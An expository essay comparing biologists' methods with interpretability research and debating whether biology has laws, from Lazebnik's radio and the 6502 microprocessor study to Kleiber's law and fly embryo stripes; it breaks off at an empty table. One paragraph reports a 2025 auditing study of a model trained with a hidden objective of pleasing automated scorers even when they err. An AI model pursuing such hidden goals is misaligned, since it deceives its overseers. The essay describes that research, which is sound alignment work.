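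Drugs per dollar is a poor measure of how useful biologists' knowledge has been, because it also reflects wages, the size of trials and the price of competing generics. The failure rate of candidates in trials is a more direct measure. About nine in ten fail, although nearly all presumably did well in cells and animals, and Scannell and Bosley report that failure is more common today than in the 1970s. Some of these failures are commercial decisions, and the standard a drug must meet has risen, but neither explains why a compound that protects mice has no effect in patients.

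Scannell and Bosley recommend that drug researchers borrow an idea from physics, the domain of validity. Physicists apply Newton's mechanics to a jumping flea and to the moons of Neptune, but know not to apply it to an electron in an atom. A biologist who shows that blocking a protein cures a mouse usually cannot say which patients, if any, the same approach would cure. Imatinib's developers had a better basis for predicting this because the enzyme they blocked in the laboratory drove the disease in nearly every patient.

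Doctors can also treat a disease reliably without a settled explanation of how the drug works. They have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades, and Scannell points out that the accepted explanation has changed during his career, though the drug has remained effective.

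## The radio and the microprocessor: biologists' methods tried on known machines

Yuri Lazebnik, a biologist at Cold Spring Harbor, studied apoptosis, the process by which cells kill themselves. Its failure can contribute to cancer, so many researchers hoped to find drug targets there. By 2002 they were publishing about 10,000 papers on it a year, yet Lazebnik felt that they understood the process less as they learned more facts. In his satirical essay *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (Lazebnik, 2002), he followed his old mathematics teacher's advice to test an approach on a problem with a known solution, and applied the biologists' approach to a broken transistor radio. The radio had about a hundred components, roughly the number of molecules in a fairly complex cell signalling pathway.

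### Lazebnik's radio

Lazebnik's imaginary biologists buy a large supply of identical working radios, open them, and sort the parts by shape and colour. Then they remove parts one at a time, or fire metal particles at the radios and note which damage stops the music. One laboratory finds that the radio needs a long extendable metal object, while another finds that it needs a graphite object. They argue about which matters more until somebody discovers a switch that determines which of the two the radio uses. Eventually they have a list of every part, every connection, and the effect of every removal.

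They can use this list to repair a radio with a burnt-out part, because the part looks different from its counterpart in a working radio. Lazebnik thought that drug companies, in constantly demanding targets, were assuming that diseases were like this. Some are, such as the leukaemia that imatinib treats.

But a radio can also fail because several adjustable components are set wrongly. For example, a coil and a capacitor together select the frequency

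f = 1 / (2π√(LC))

where L is the coil's inductance and C the capacitor's capacitance. With 200 microhenries and 127 picofarads, the radio picks up stations near 1,000 kilohertz. If C is 10 per cent too high, f falls to about 950 kilohertz, which is several stations away. The capacitor looks the same as before and has the same connections. Removing it from a working radio would show that the radio needs it, but not that its value was wrong in the broken one.

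An engineer's circuit diagram gives a capacitor's capacitance but not its colour. It uses standard symbols, so any engineer can read it, recognise modules such as an amplifier, and calculate what the circuit will do. Lazebnik wanted biologists to adopt a formal, quantitative language like this to replace diagrams with a favourite protein in the middle and arrows in all directions. When colleagues said that cells were too complex for this, he replied that an approach that fails on a simple system is unlikely to work on a complex one. Others objected that biologists knew too little, but he thought a formal description would show them what to measure. Biochemists, for example, had discovered new enzymes by noticing that a measured rate differed from the calculated one.

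Lazebnik was right that biologists need the numbers, as the repression formula for the lac operon shows. They also got some of the language he wanted, including a standard computer format for models of cells, published in 2003. But the format does not supply the numbers that go into a model, many of which biologists still have to measure. Lazebnik admitted that his own radio stayed broken partly because he had lost its circuit diagram.

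### A processor as a model organism

A radio is much simpler than a brain, so Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, repeated the exercise on a computer chip and actually carried out the experiments. The chip was the MOS 6502 of 1975, which ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console. It has 3,510 transistors of the main type, each an electronic switch. Enthusiasts had already photographed the chip, worked out its wiring and written a simulator. Jonas and Kording ran the first ten seconds of three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, on the simulator and recorded the state of every transistor.

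Engineers know how this processor works. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it into signals that switch on the relevant parts of the chip, carries it out, and moves on to the next one. An instruction might be to add two numbers held in registers, small stores inside the processor. The part that does the arithmetic contains adders, which are built from logic gates, each made of a few transistors.

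Jonas and Kording hoped the methods of neuroscience would lead towards a description like this. They already had a simulation that reproduced everything the chip did, but a person can run a simulation without understanding it. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) draws the same distinction by requiring a summary of a computation to be economical as well as faithful.

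### What each method returned

Analyzing the wiring gave the most encouraging result. *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics* (2014), an earlier paper by Jonas and Kording, used an algorithm to sort the transistors around three registers by their pattern of connections. The resulting groups made sense to computer architects. One held transistors that store information from one tick of the chip's clock to the next, and another controlled the registers' access to a shared set of wires. But nobody could have worked out from these groups that the processor reads and carries out instructions.

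In their lesion experiments, Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether each of three games still drew its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors left all three games able to start, while disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three. Another 200 were necessary for two games and 186 for only one. The 186 belong to general-purpose circuits such as adders, which one game happened to use in its opening seconds and the others did not, so it would be a mistake to call some of them "Donkey Kong transistors".

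A tuning curve shows how a neuron's activity depends on some property of what an animal sees or does. Jonas and Kording counted how often each transistor switched on and compared this with the brightness of the pixel the game had just drawn. A few transistors switched on much more often at a certain brightness, though none of the five they illustrate directly helps set the brightness. The correlation probably arose because the games drew pixels of different brightness at different stages, and the transistors were more active at some stages than others.

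Correlations between transistors were weak, as they often are between neurons. This suggested that the transistors were nearly independent, but treating them as independent gave badly wrong predictions for larger groups. Small correlations can add up. If each pair among n transistors has a correlation ρ, the variance of the number that switch on together is

1 + (n − 1)ρ

times what it would be if they were independent. With the 64 transistors that Jonas and Kording sampled, a correlation of only 0.05 would multiply the variance by about four. Neuroscientists have taken similar statistics as a clue to how neurons interact, but the chip produced them with very simple interactions.

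Jonas and Kording also averaged the activity within regions of the chip, much as an electrode in the brain picks up the combined signal of many cells. The averages showed rhythms that differed between regions and looked like those of a brain, but these rhythms were by-products of the computation. They also applied Granger causality, a test in which X is taken to influence Y if X's past improves a forecast of Y that already uses Y's own past. The test correctly indicated that the registers affect the accumulator, a store for results. For Pitfall, it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers, and for Donkey Kong it falsely indicated communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently.

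Finally, they used dimensionality reduction, which describes many signals as mixtures of a few. Their version approximates the table of activity X, with a row for each transistor and a column for each moment, as

X ≈ WH

where H contains six patterns over time and W says how much of each pattern each transistor follows. Two of the patterns tracked the chip's clock, and another tracked whether it was reading from memory or writing to it. These findings were correct. However, Jonas and Kording recognised the patterns by comparing them with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew, and they had chosen the number six by hand because it gave the most interpretable result. A neuroscientist has no such list for a brain.

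### The replies

When Jonas presented the work at a workshop, some neuroscientists said they had long had the same idea, and others accused him of attacking a straw man. According to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". A processor's software is separate from its hardware, but in a brain "the software is the hardware". Brains also evolved, contain many back-up circuits, and change as they learn.

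Many of the differences between the chip and a brain should have made the chip easier to analyse. It behaves the same way every time, it has one main type of transistor where a human brain has hundreds of types of neuron, and researchers can run any experiment on it. But Sejnowski's point about software weakens the result on tuning curves. An adder may work on a character's position at one moment and the score at the next, so its transistors may have no stable relation to the picture. A neuron in the visual system probably has a more consistent function. The chip result therefore shows that tuning curves can mislead, but not how often they do so in brains.

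The problem also occurs in systems without separate software. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2022) cites several studies in which the tuning of single artificial neurons mattered much less for a network's performance than neuroscientists would expect. In some, strong selectivity was even associated with worse performance.

In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017), Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues object to how Jonas and Kording's experiments treated behaviour. Nobody was playing the games, and the experiments tested no hypothesis about what the chip had to do. An engineer who wanted to copy the machine would first study how the characters move, how the score changes and what the joystick does, and then ask how the chip produces this behaviour.

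Their best example is the barn owl, which can locate prey in the dark because a sound from one side reaches the nearer ear first. In 1948 the psychologist Lloyd Jeffress proposed how a nervous system might measure the difference. Suppose that a sound reaches the left ear at time t₁ and the right ear at t₂, and that nerve fibres of different lengths delay the two signals by a and b on their way to a neuron that fires only when both arrive together. It fires when

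t₂ − t₁ = a − b

so neurons with different delays respond to sounds from different directions. Biologists later looked for such delays and coincidence detectors in the owl, and largely confirmed the idea. Krakauer and colleagues doubt that anyone would have recognised the circuit from recordings and anatomy alone. Gerbils, however, turned out to solve the same problem with a different algorithm.

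This reply is good advice, but it does not contradict the chip study. Jonas and Kording say that they could have searched for adders if they had known that processors contain them, and Krakauer and colleagues cite the study to support their own view. No one has shown that starting from the games would reveal the processor's design. Much of what an engineer learned from Donkey Kong would be about the game's program, which is stored outside the processor.

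Biologists' standard methods have explained real circuits. Jacob and Monod worked out the lac operon largely by breaking its parts, the approach Lazebnik mocked, and Chalfie and Sulston explained the worm's response to touch by killing cells and consulting a wiring diagram. In both cases the researchers studied one narrow function and knew what different hypotheses predicted. Jonas and Kording, by contrast, disabled transistors while the chip was doing many things at once, and they accept that doing so would have told them more if the chip had been repeating a single operation.

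Their narrower conclusion, that more data of the same kind will not by itself produce an explanation, therefore still holds. *A dynamical perspective* describes a similar problem in the study of gene regulation in single cells, where the measurements are very detailed but there is often no satisfying account of the underlying network.

### Two tests for an interpretability tool

Researchers who study artificial neural networks have borrowed or reinvented many of these methods, and have run into the same problems. The Transmitter's *Trading places* describes "localization illusions", in which changing one part of a network alters a specific behaviour even though the function is not located there. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a network may contain information it never uses, and that when researchers disable one component,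 others may partly compensate.

A method for interpreting networks should recover the answer where people already know it, and find nothing where there is nothing to find. It has to do both, since a method that reported an adder in every circuit would never miss one. Suppose that a method reports a mechanism with probability s when the mechanism exists and with probability f when it does not. A positive report then changes the odds that the mechanism exists by

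odds after = odds before × s/f

If s is 0.9 and f is 0.1, the odds rise ninefold. If both are 0.9, the report is worthless, however convincing it looks.

Brain research has a famous example of a method detecting something that wasn't there. In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A common analysis indicated activity in the salmon's brain. The apparent activity disappeared when they corrected for the thousands of places they had tested.

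### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that researchers train to rebuild another network's activations from a long list of candidate features, using only a few of them at a time. They hope each feature will stand for one recognisable thing, even though the original neurons often respond to several.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this tool on the equivalent of the dead salmon in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia, a public family of transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, with 70 million to about 7 billion weights. They compared the trained models with versions that had random weights and so had learned nothing about language. Some of these versions were the models before training. In others, the researchers had replaced the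 trained weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance.

To score the features automatically, they gave a separate language model passages in which a feature was active and asked it to describe what the feature responded to. They then showed it passages with certain words marked and asked it to judge, from the description, whether the feature was active on those words. The score is the probability that it rates a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

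In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The autoencoder also rebuilt the activations of both versions with broadly similar accuracy. The scores were close to chance only in a control where Heap and colleagues replaced each occurrence of a word with different random noise.

The control suggests why random networks score so well. A transformer represents each word by a list of numbers, which is normally the same every time the word occurs. If x is such a list, and a few active features z produce it through x = Dz, then multiplying it by a random table of weights W gives

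Wx = (WD)z

The same few features still describe the result, with WD in place of D. Real transformers do more than multiply, but Heap and colleagues found in small examples that this structure can remain after the other steps too. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature that responds to a single word, and so is easy to describe, even in an untrained network.

The features themselves did differ. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each one's activity was spread over different words, using the entropy

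H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the activity that falls on word i. (Strictly, the models work with tokens, which can be parts of words.) H is 0 for a feature that responds to one word and 3 for one that responds equally to eight. In the trained models it rose in later layers, as one would expect if the features became more abstract. In the random models it stayed low. But it was also high in the noise control, where the features meant nothing, so a high entropy is a good sign only in combination with a good description.

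The paper's title is stronger than its results. In the smallest models, random networks scored noticeably lower than trained ones. Earlier tests had also distinguished trained networks from random ones, in a single-layer language model and in models trained on chess games. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score does not show that sparse autoencoders have found something a network has learned.

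A random transformer is also an imperfect baseline, because the text it processes has its own structure. Biologists had a similar problem with network motifs, where the patterns that looked surprising depended on which randomised network they used for comparison. A claim that a feature exists only because of training needs a comparison with an untrained network, but this comparison cannot show whether the trained network uses the feature.

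### Networks with known answers

To test whether autoencoders recover a known answer, Heap and colleagues repeated an experiment by Lee Sharkey and colleagues, who had generated artificial data from features they had chosen. The autoencoder recovered these features almost perfectly, but only if its list of features was long enough and the penalty for using many at once was neither too weak nor too strong. With artificial data, researchers can see which penalty works by comparing the results with the true features, but they can't do this with a real language model because its true features are unknown.

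Others have built whole networks to run known algorithms. In 2023 David Lindner and colleagues at Google DeepMind released Tracr, which translates a short program, such as one that sorts a list, directly into the weights of a transformer. The person who wrote the program therefore knows what each part of the network does. Arthur Conmy and colleagues used two such networks to check ACDC, a method that removes connections one by one and restores those whose removal changes the output. With suitable settings, ACDC recovered the known circuits.

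Networks made with Tracr are much tidier than ordinarily trained ones, so a method may do well on them and fail on a language model. In 2024 Rohan Gupta and colleagues tried to narrow this gap with InterpBench, a set of small transformers trained to follow known algorithms but with weights more like those of ordinary networks. ACDC was again among the more accurate methods. But the InterpBench networks are still tiny, and each does only one task.

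Lindsay raises a different concern, that researchers who know the answer may steer a method towards it without noticing. She prefers to use networks that nobody understands yet and to check each proposed explanation with further experiments. Another solution is to hide the answer from the researchers, as the organisers of the DREAM contests did with gene networks.

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2025. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to please the automated systems that score models' answers, even where those systems make mistakes. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it. The fourth could talk to the model but had no access to its weights or training data. The successful teams combined sparse autoencoders with searches of the training data and direct questioning of the model, so the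 contest does not show how much the autoencoders contributed.

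## Whether biology has laws

Lazebnik's imaginary biologists took their radios apart because they had no general theory of radios. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether biology has general laws of its own. Such laws would spare biologists some of the work of taking systems apart.

Much of the argument concerns Gregor Mendel's rule of segregation. Most animals and plants that reproduce sexually have two copies of each gene, one from each parent. According to Mendel's rule, half of an organism's eggs or sperm receive one copy and half receive the other.

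### Beatty's argument

Beatty (1995), in *The Evolutionary Contingency Thesis*, denies that this rule, or any other in biology, is a law. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A law is more than a generalisation that happens to be true. Nature must rule out exceptions to it.
2. Every generalisation about living things either follows from mathematics, physics and chemistry (plus facts about starting conditions) or is distinctively biological.
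3. A distinctively biological generalisation is true only because evolution made it true.
4. Evolution could have had a different result, and may still undo the result it had.
5. So nature does not rule out exceptions to any distinctively biological generalisation.
6. Therefore biology has no laws of its own.

Philosophers usually illustrate premise 1 by comparing gold with enriched uranium. There is probably no solid ball of either metal 100 metres wide anywhere. Only the absence of the uranium ball reflects a law, because that much enriched uranium would explode.

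The Krebs cycle, a series of reactions that cells use to get energy from food, illustrates premise 2. The reactions occur as a matter of chemistry when the right enzymes are present, but it is a fact of biology that nearly all organisms that breathe oxygen rely on them and that some organisms bypass two of the steps.

To support premise 3, Beatty borrows a joke from Delbrück, who compared natural selection to an over-eager assistant who throws away any data that conflict with the professor's theory. Selection produces a rule by eliminating the exceptions, but it can also produce exceptions. Genes control what share of an organism's offspring inherit each copy of a gene, so mutation and selection can change that share. In fruit flies, a group of genes called Segregation Distorter disables sperm that lack it, so a male with one copy passes it to at least 95 per cent of his offspring instead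 of half.

The argument also applies to the theory of evolution. If two versions of a gene have frequencies p and q and mating is random, then the three possible pairs should have frequencies p², 2pq and q². Biologists call this the Hardy–Weinberg law. It follows from Mendel's rule of segregation, so if segregation is a product of evolution, this "law" is also a product of evolution.

Beatty argues that adding the circumstances in which selection favours the rule would not rescue it, because the same circumstances can lead to different results. Mutations occur in no fixed order, and there is often more than one good solution to a problem. For example, warm-blooded animals tend to be larger in cold climates, because a large body loses heat more slowly for its size. But there are many exceptions, since thicker fur or a burrow also keeps an animal warm. Specifying all the relevant genes and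 every chemical step from the genes to the trait might yield a real law, but Beatty thinks it would be a law of chemistry.

Some biological generalisations are more contingent than others, and he admits that his thesis may be too simple about this. He also does not claim to know that the laws of physics had to be as they are.

### Conditional laws, stability and invariance

Sober (1997), in *Two Outbreaks of Lawlessness in Recent Philosophy of Biology*, accepts that segregation is contingent but thinks that this implies a law in the background. Suppose that certain conditions, I, caused organisms to evolve equal segregation. Then there is a second generalisation:

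(L) If conditions I hold at one time, segregation will be equal afterwards.

Segregation depends on I, but L need not depend on anything. Scientists who say that I caused equal segregation normally expect something like L to be true.

Nobody has written out I in full, and L may turn out to be a truth of mathematics. Sober is happy with that, because he thinks that the laws of evolution are mathematical truths. His main example is a theorem that Ronald Fisher published in 1930. In its simplest form, for organisms that reproduce without sex, let type i make up a share pᵢ of the population and grow at a rate wᵢ, and let w̄ be the average growth rate. The share of type i changes at the rate pᵢ(wᵢ − w̄), so the average changes at the rate

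dw̄/dt = Σ wᵢpᵢ(wᵢ − w̄) = Σ pᵢ(wᵢ − w̄)²

which is the variance in growth rates. If half the bacteria in a flask grow at a rate of 1.0 per hour and half at 1.2, the average rises by 0.01 per hour each hour, at least to begin with. No experiment could refute the theorem. Sober therefore agrees with Beatty that there are no *empirical* laws of evolution, and disagrees only about whether laws have to be empirical. This concedes a lot, because the theorem does not tell a biologist which types will arise or how fast they will grow.

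Sober has a better reply to another of Beatty's arguments. Biologists often argue about how widely a theory applies, such as how many genes follow the lac operon model, and Beatty takes this as a sign that biology has no laws. Sober answers that physicists also ask which forces matter in a given case. Gravity and air resistance both affect a parachutist, but that is no evidence against the law of free fall.

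Mitchell (1997), in *Pragmatic Laws*, objects that Sober's letter I hides what is special about biology. It stands for a long list of unstable conditions, and a small change in one of them might lead to a very different result. Physical laws also depend on conditions. Fourier's law, which describes how heat flows through a material, presupposes a universe that has not reached a uniform temperature, but this has been true since shortly after the Big Bang, so nobody mentions it. Mitchell would therefore replace the division between laws and accidents with differences of degree in how stable a generalisation's conditions are and how strongly they determine the outcome. She concedes that most of physics may lie far from biology on such a scale.

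Woodward (2001), in *Law and Explanation in Biology*, argues that a generalisation can be stable without being explanatory. Every region of space contains faint radiation at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. This pattern is extremely stable, but warming one region would not warm the others, so the temperature of one does not explain the temperature of another. An explanatory generalisation has to be *invariant*, which means that it continues to hold under at least some interventions that change one of its variables. For example, the force of a spring is proportional to how far it is stretched only up to a limit, but the rule still explains the force within that limit.

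Mendel's rule passes this test. Suppose that a harmful version of a gene has frequency q, and that it affects only individuals with two copies, reducing their chance of survival by a fraction s. If mating is random, Mendel's rule implies that in one generation q changes by

Δq = −s p q² / (1 − s q²)

where p = 1 − q. With s = 0.2, a frequency of 0.5 falls to 0.47, but a frequency of 0.1 falls only to 0.098. This helps to explain why rare inherited diseases persist. The explanation works as long as changes in q or s do not disrupt segregation itself, and usually they do not. It does not matter that some fruit flies break the rule, or that evolution may one day abolish it.

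Woodward concedes that segregation may not be a law, but he thinks it matters little whether we call it one. *Laws, Mechanisms, and Models*, a chapter introducing the philosophy of biology, similarly treats whether to use the word "law" as a mostly verbal question. Woodward (2018) later defended invariance as an account of laws themselves in *Laws*. Invariance is the most useful of these ideas for scientists because they can test for it by changing one quantity and seeing whether the relationship holds.

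### Explaining by mechanisms

Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking about Mechanisms*, argue that molecular biologists and neuroscientists explain mainly by describing mechanisms. In their account, a mechanism consists of entities, such as molecules, and activities, such as binding or diffusing, organised so that they regularly produce a change from a starting condition to an end condition. For example, a description without gaps of the steps by which a cell copies its DNA explains the copying, and saying that a law governs it would add nothing. They think universal laws have "few, if any, applications" in these two fields, though they accept that neuroscientists use Ohm's law. They do not claim that all scientific explanations describe mechanisms.

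Jacob and Monod's account of the lac operon fits this description well. But one of Machamer and colleagues' examples is less convincing now. They wrote that no law describes the regularities in how proteins bind to DNA, whereas the repression formula now predicts how much such binding reduces expression. Beatty could reply that the formula is statistical physics applied to a binding energy that evolution happened to produce.

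Principles that apply to many different mechanisms, which systems biologists call design principles, are a harder test. *Revisiting Generality in Biology* (Green, 2015) defines them as general relations of dependence between structures and functions, given a set of formal constraints. Integral feedback is an example, since it works in bacteria, yeast and engineered circuits, with different molecules in each. Someone could list every step in *E. coli*'s chemotaxis and still not see why adaptation survives large changes in enzyme levels.

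In *Systems Biology and Mechanistic Explanation*, Brigandt, Green and O'Malley conclude that design principles explain the organisation and behaviour of systems in general, but not specific mechanisms. They argue that explaining a complex mechanism requires a mathematical model of how it changes over time, so the two kinds of explanation often depend on each other. *Design Principles as Minimal Models* goes further and calls explanations based on design principles non-causal. This seems wrong for chemotaxis, where the equation for integral feedback predicts what happens to the receptors when someone changes the amount of an enzyme. Philosophers have begun to apply the mechanistic account to neural networks. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) doubt that there is only one correct way to divide a network into parts.

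### Metabolic rate and body size

If biology has quantitative laws, the best-known candidate is Kleiber's law. In 1932 Max Kleiber, an animal scientist in California, compared the energy use of resting birds and mammals of very different sizes. The results fitted

R = c M^(3/4)

where R is the metabolic rate, M is body mass and c is a constant. An animal 10,000 times as heavy as another therefore uses 1,000 times as much energy. Biologists had expected an exponent of 2/3, because an animal loses heat through its skin and surface area grows as the two-thirds power of volume. That would give a factor of only 464.

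In 1997 the physicist Geoffrey West and the ecologists James Brown and Brian Enquist derived the 3/4 from the geometry of blood vessels. They assumed that the vessels branch until they reach every part of the body, that the capillaries (the smallest vessels) are the same size in every mammal, and that evolution has minimised the energy needed to pump the blood. The derivation has four steps:

1. Each capillary supplies the same amount of oxygen, so an animal's metabolic rate is proportional to its number of capillaries, N.
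2. Pumping takes least energy if the branches of a large vessel have the same total cross-section as the vessel itself. The aorta, the main artery, then has N times the cross-section of one capillary.
3. To serve the whole volume of the body, the aorta has to be about N^(1/3) times as long as a capillary. Its volume is therefore N × N^(1/3) = N^(4/3) times as great, and the other vessels only multiply this by a constant.
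4. Blood volume is proportional to body mass, so M is proportional to N^(4/3).

It follows that N, and with it the metabolic rate, is proportional to M^(3/4).

Both the exponent and the derivation are in dispute, though *Laws, Mechanisms, and Models* treats them as settled. In 2003 Craig White and Roger Seymour analysed 619 species of mammal and found an exponent of about 2/3. They corrected for body temperature and left out animals such as cattle, which are hard to measure at rest because they are almost always digesting. In 2010 Tom Kolokotrones and colleagues found that no single exponent fits. On a logarithmic graph the data curve upwards, with a slope of about 0.6 for the smallest mammals and nearly 0.9 for the largest. Earlier researchers had probably disagreed partly because they fitted straight lines to different stretches of this curve. Also in 2010, John DeLong and colleagues estimated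 higher exponents outside the animals, about 1 for single-celled organisms with a nucleus and well above 1 for bacteria.

In 2001 Peter Dodds, Daniel Rothman and Joshua Weitz argued that derivations of the 3/4 exponent needed assumptions too doubtful to justify rejecting 2/3. In 2008 Van Savage and colleagues pointed out that the theory's derivation gives exactly 3/4 only for an infinitely large network. Friction matters more in narrow vessels, so the derivation's second step fails there, and these vessels hold a larger share of the blood in small animals. For mammals of realistic sizes, the theory predicts an average exponent of about 0.81, with a steeper slope among small animals, but the measured slope is steeper among large ones. Supporters have adjusted the model to fit the measured curve, but the adjusted model no longer derives a universal exponent from geometry.

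Across mammals, energy use rises more slowly than mass, and a vet can use this to scale a drug dose from a dog to a horse. Physicists can predict when the gas law will fail and by how much, but nobody can yet do this for the formula relating energy use to mass.

### How bacteria divide up their protein

A rule about growing bacteria has held up better. In 1958 Moselio Schaechter, Ole Maaløe and Niels Kjeldgaard grew *Salmonella* in about twenty different broths. The size of the cells and the amount of DNA and RNA in them depended on how fast they grew, and hardly at all on what they ate. Faster-growing cells contained more RNA, most of which is in ribosomes.

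In 2010 Matthew Scott, Terence Hwa and colleagues reported a simple formula for *E. coli*:

φR = φ0 + λ/κ

Here φR is the share of a cell's protein in ribosomes and their helper proteins, and λ is the growth rate. The constants are roughly φ0 = 0.07 and κ = 5.9 per hour. When λ is 1 per hour, a population doubles every 42 minutes, and φR should be 24 per cent.

The formula holds because ribosomes make all the protein, including their own. Let M be the total mass of protein. If idle ribosomes make up a share φ0 of it, and each unit of working ribosomes makes κ units of protein per hour, then the cell makes protein at the rate κ(φR − φ0)M. In steady growth, protein also increases at the rate λM. Setting the two rates equal gives the formula. The value of κ is plausible. A ribosome and the proteins that assist it contain about 12,000 amino acids, and the ribosome joins up to about 20 a second,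 so in an hour it can make about six times as much protein as they contain.

Scott and colleagues used the rule to predict what happens when a cell has to make a protein that it does not need. They divided the cell's protein into a fixed part and a part, φmax, that the cell can reallocate. The flexible part contains ribosomes, the enzymes that process food, and any useless protein, φU. Faster growth requires proportionally more of the enzymes, so their share is λ/ν, where ν is larger on richer food. Adding up the flexible part gives

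φ0 + λ/κ + λ/ν + φU = φmax

and therefore

λ = λ₀ [1 − φU/(φmax − φ0)]

where λ₀ is the growth rate without the useless protein. They found φmax in a separate experiment. An antibiotic that slows the ribosomes makes cells build more of them, and the ribosomes' share approaches about 0.55 as growth approaches zero. So φmax − φ0 is about 0.48. If useless protein makes up 12 per cent of the total, growth should slow by a quarter, and a doubling time of 42 minutes should become 55. When the researchers forced cells to make β-galactosidase without lactose, growth slowed roughly as predicted, although they had not fitted the line to these data.

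The rule also passes Woodward's test. Mutants with slow ribosomes have a lower κ and need more ribosomes to grow at the same rate, as the formula implies. But the simple derivation is only approximate. In 2016 Xiongfeng Dai and colleagues found that in very slow-growing cells, ribosomes work at about half speed and more of them are idle.

Beatty could say that the rule is mostly arithmetic, since shares of protein must add up to one, and this is partly right. But arithmetic does not require a cell to match its ribosomes to its growth rate. A cell that kept a large reserve of idle ribosomes in every broth would break the rule without breaking any law of physics. It would grow more slowly than its competitors, which is presumably why *E. coli* keeps only a small reserve.

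### Predicting the stripes of a fly embryo

Embryonic development looks like a much less promising place to find general principles. In 2003 an essay in The New York Review of Books described a model of how a fruit fly's body segments form. The model had 136 equations and about 50 unmeasured parameters, and the essay reported that no plausible values reproduced the real pattern, which was true only of the first version. George von Dassow and colleagues, who built the model, added two connections and found that about one in 200 random sets of parameters then worked. The essay also reported Keller's complaint, which is harder to answer, that even a successful model of this kind would be too messy to help anyone understand development.

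A Princeton group that included William Bialek began instead with what the network does for the embryo. About three hours after the egg is laid, a fly embryo is half a millimetre long and has a layer of nuclei just under its surface. Substances from the mother control four *gap genes*, whose proteins form broad bands along the body. These proteins then control other genes, which are active in seven narrow stripes that mark out the future segments.

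Mariela Petkova and colleagues asked in 2019 how precisely the four gap proteins specify a nucleus's position. They measured the average level of each protein at every position x in normal embryos, and how the levels varied from one embryo to another. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each position for any set of four levels, g:

P(x|g) = P(g|x) P(x) / P(g)

In normal embryos the most probable position was correct to within about 1 per cent of the embryo's length, roughly the distance between neighbouring nuclei.

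Petkova and colleagues tested the idea on mutants that lacked one or more of the mother's signals. Losing these signals shifts the bands of gap protein. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a stripe normally forms 47 per cent of the way along the embryo. If the nuclei at 55 per cent in a mutant have the protein levels normally found at 47 per cent, the stripe should form at 55 per cent. They measured the gap proteins in the mutants and used the formula from normal embryos, without adjusting any parameters, to predict the stripes' positions. The predictions agreed well with the observed stripes.

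The prediction needed a lot of data, including gap protein measurements from the mutants themselves. The formula cannot predict what a mutation will do to the gap proteins, or show how the DNA beside a stripe gene combines their signals. But it shows that the stripe genes respond almost as well as the information in the gap proteins allows, which no list of binding sites would have revealed.

In 2025 Thomas Sokolowski, Bialek and colleagues tried to derive the gap gene network itself. They built a detailed model with more than 50 parameters, such as the strengths of the interactions between genes, and limited the number of molecules the embryo could use. They then searched for the parameter values that gave the most information about position, without fitting them to data from the fly. They measured this information as mutual information, which others also use to infer gene networks. The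 best networks closely resembled the real one, both in the pattern of bands and in which genes affect which.

This is the closest anyone has come to deriving a particular gene network from a general principle. But the researchers already knew the fly's network when they decided what to maximise, and they took the number of gap genes and the mother's signals as given. They also concluded that the problem may have several good solutions and that related species may use different ones, which is Beatty's point about functional equivalence in a form that researchers can calculate.

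### Where regularities appear

Virus shells obey one of the most exact rules in biology. A roughly spherical shell built from identical proteins usually has 60T of them, where

T = h² + hk + k²

and h and k are whole numbers. The smallest possible numbers are therefore 60, 180, 240 and 420. *Laws of biological design*, a reply to Beatty, argues that this is a distinctively biological law even if the existence of such viruses is an accident of evolution. The rule comes from geometry, since there are only a few ways to close a shell while giving every protein nearly the same neighbours. Some viruses get around it because their proteins are flexible. The shell of SV40, a monkey virus, has 360 main proteins where the formula gives 420. A tight constraint leaves evolution few alternatives, but it helps to know what an exception would require. The central dogma has lasted for a similar reason,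 because a cell would need a great deal of new machinery to break it.

Other regularities concern totals and averages. *Laws, Mechanisms, and Models* suggests imagining that two parts of a system trade places. Swapping two molecules in a gas changes nothing that matters, while swapping a chromosome with a ribosome would ruin a cell. A population of animals lies in between. This partial interchangeability helps explain why evolutionary biologists can prove theorems about fitness even though, as Sober remarks, a fit zebra, a fit dandelion and a fit bacterium have almost nothing physical in common. A total need not follow a simple law, however. Metabolic rate, for example, combines the work of organs whose proportions differ between species, whereas a single kind of machine, the ribosome, makes all of a bacterium's protein.

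Optimisation can make a system predictable when selection for some function has been strong and researchers can calculate the physical limit on how well any system could perform it. The gap genes seem to be such a case. If several ways of performing the function are equally good, the calculation will not show which one evolved. Orchids, which Darwin studied, probably evolved from a single ancestor, but their flowers have been modified in many different ways to attract insects. Owls and gerbils use different algorithms to locate sounds. Knowing what a nervous system has to do may therefore tell a biologist how well it could perform the task without revealing the circuit.

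## Neural networks studied as physics and as biology

A physics-style theory might work better for neural networks than it has for living things. The people who train a network choose the loss and know exactly how each training step changes the weights, whereas biologists can only guess what evolution has optimised an organism for.

Simon and colleagues believe that such a theory is already emerging. They want it to predict averages, such as the loss a network will reach, and they leave the detailed study of its parts to interpretability researchers. (Others study models much as psychologists study people, through their answers alone.) Their case rests on five kinds of evidence:

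| Evidence | Example from neural networks | Parallel in physics |
|---|---|---|
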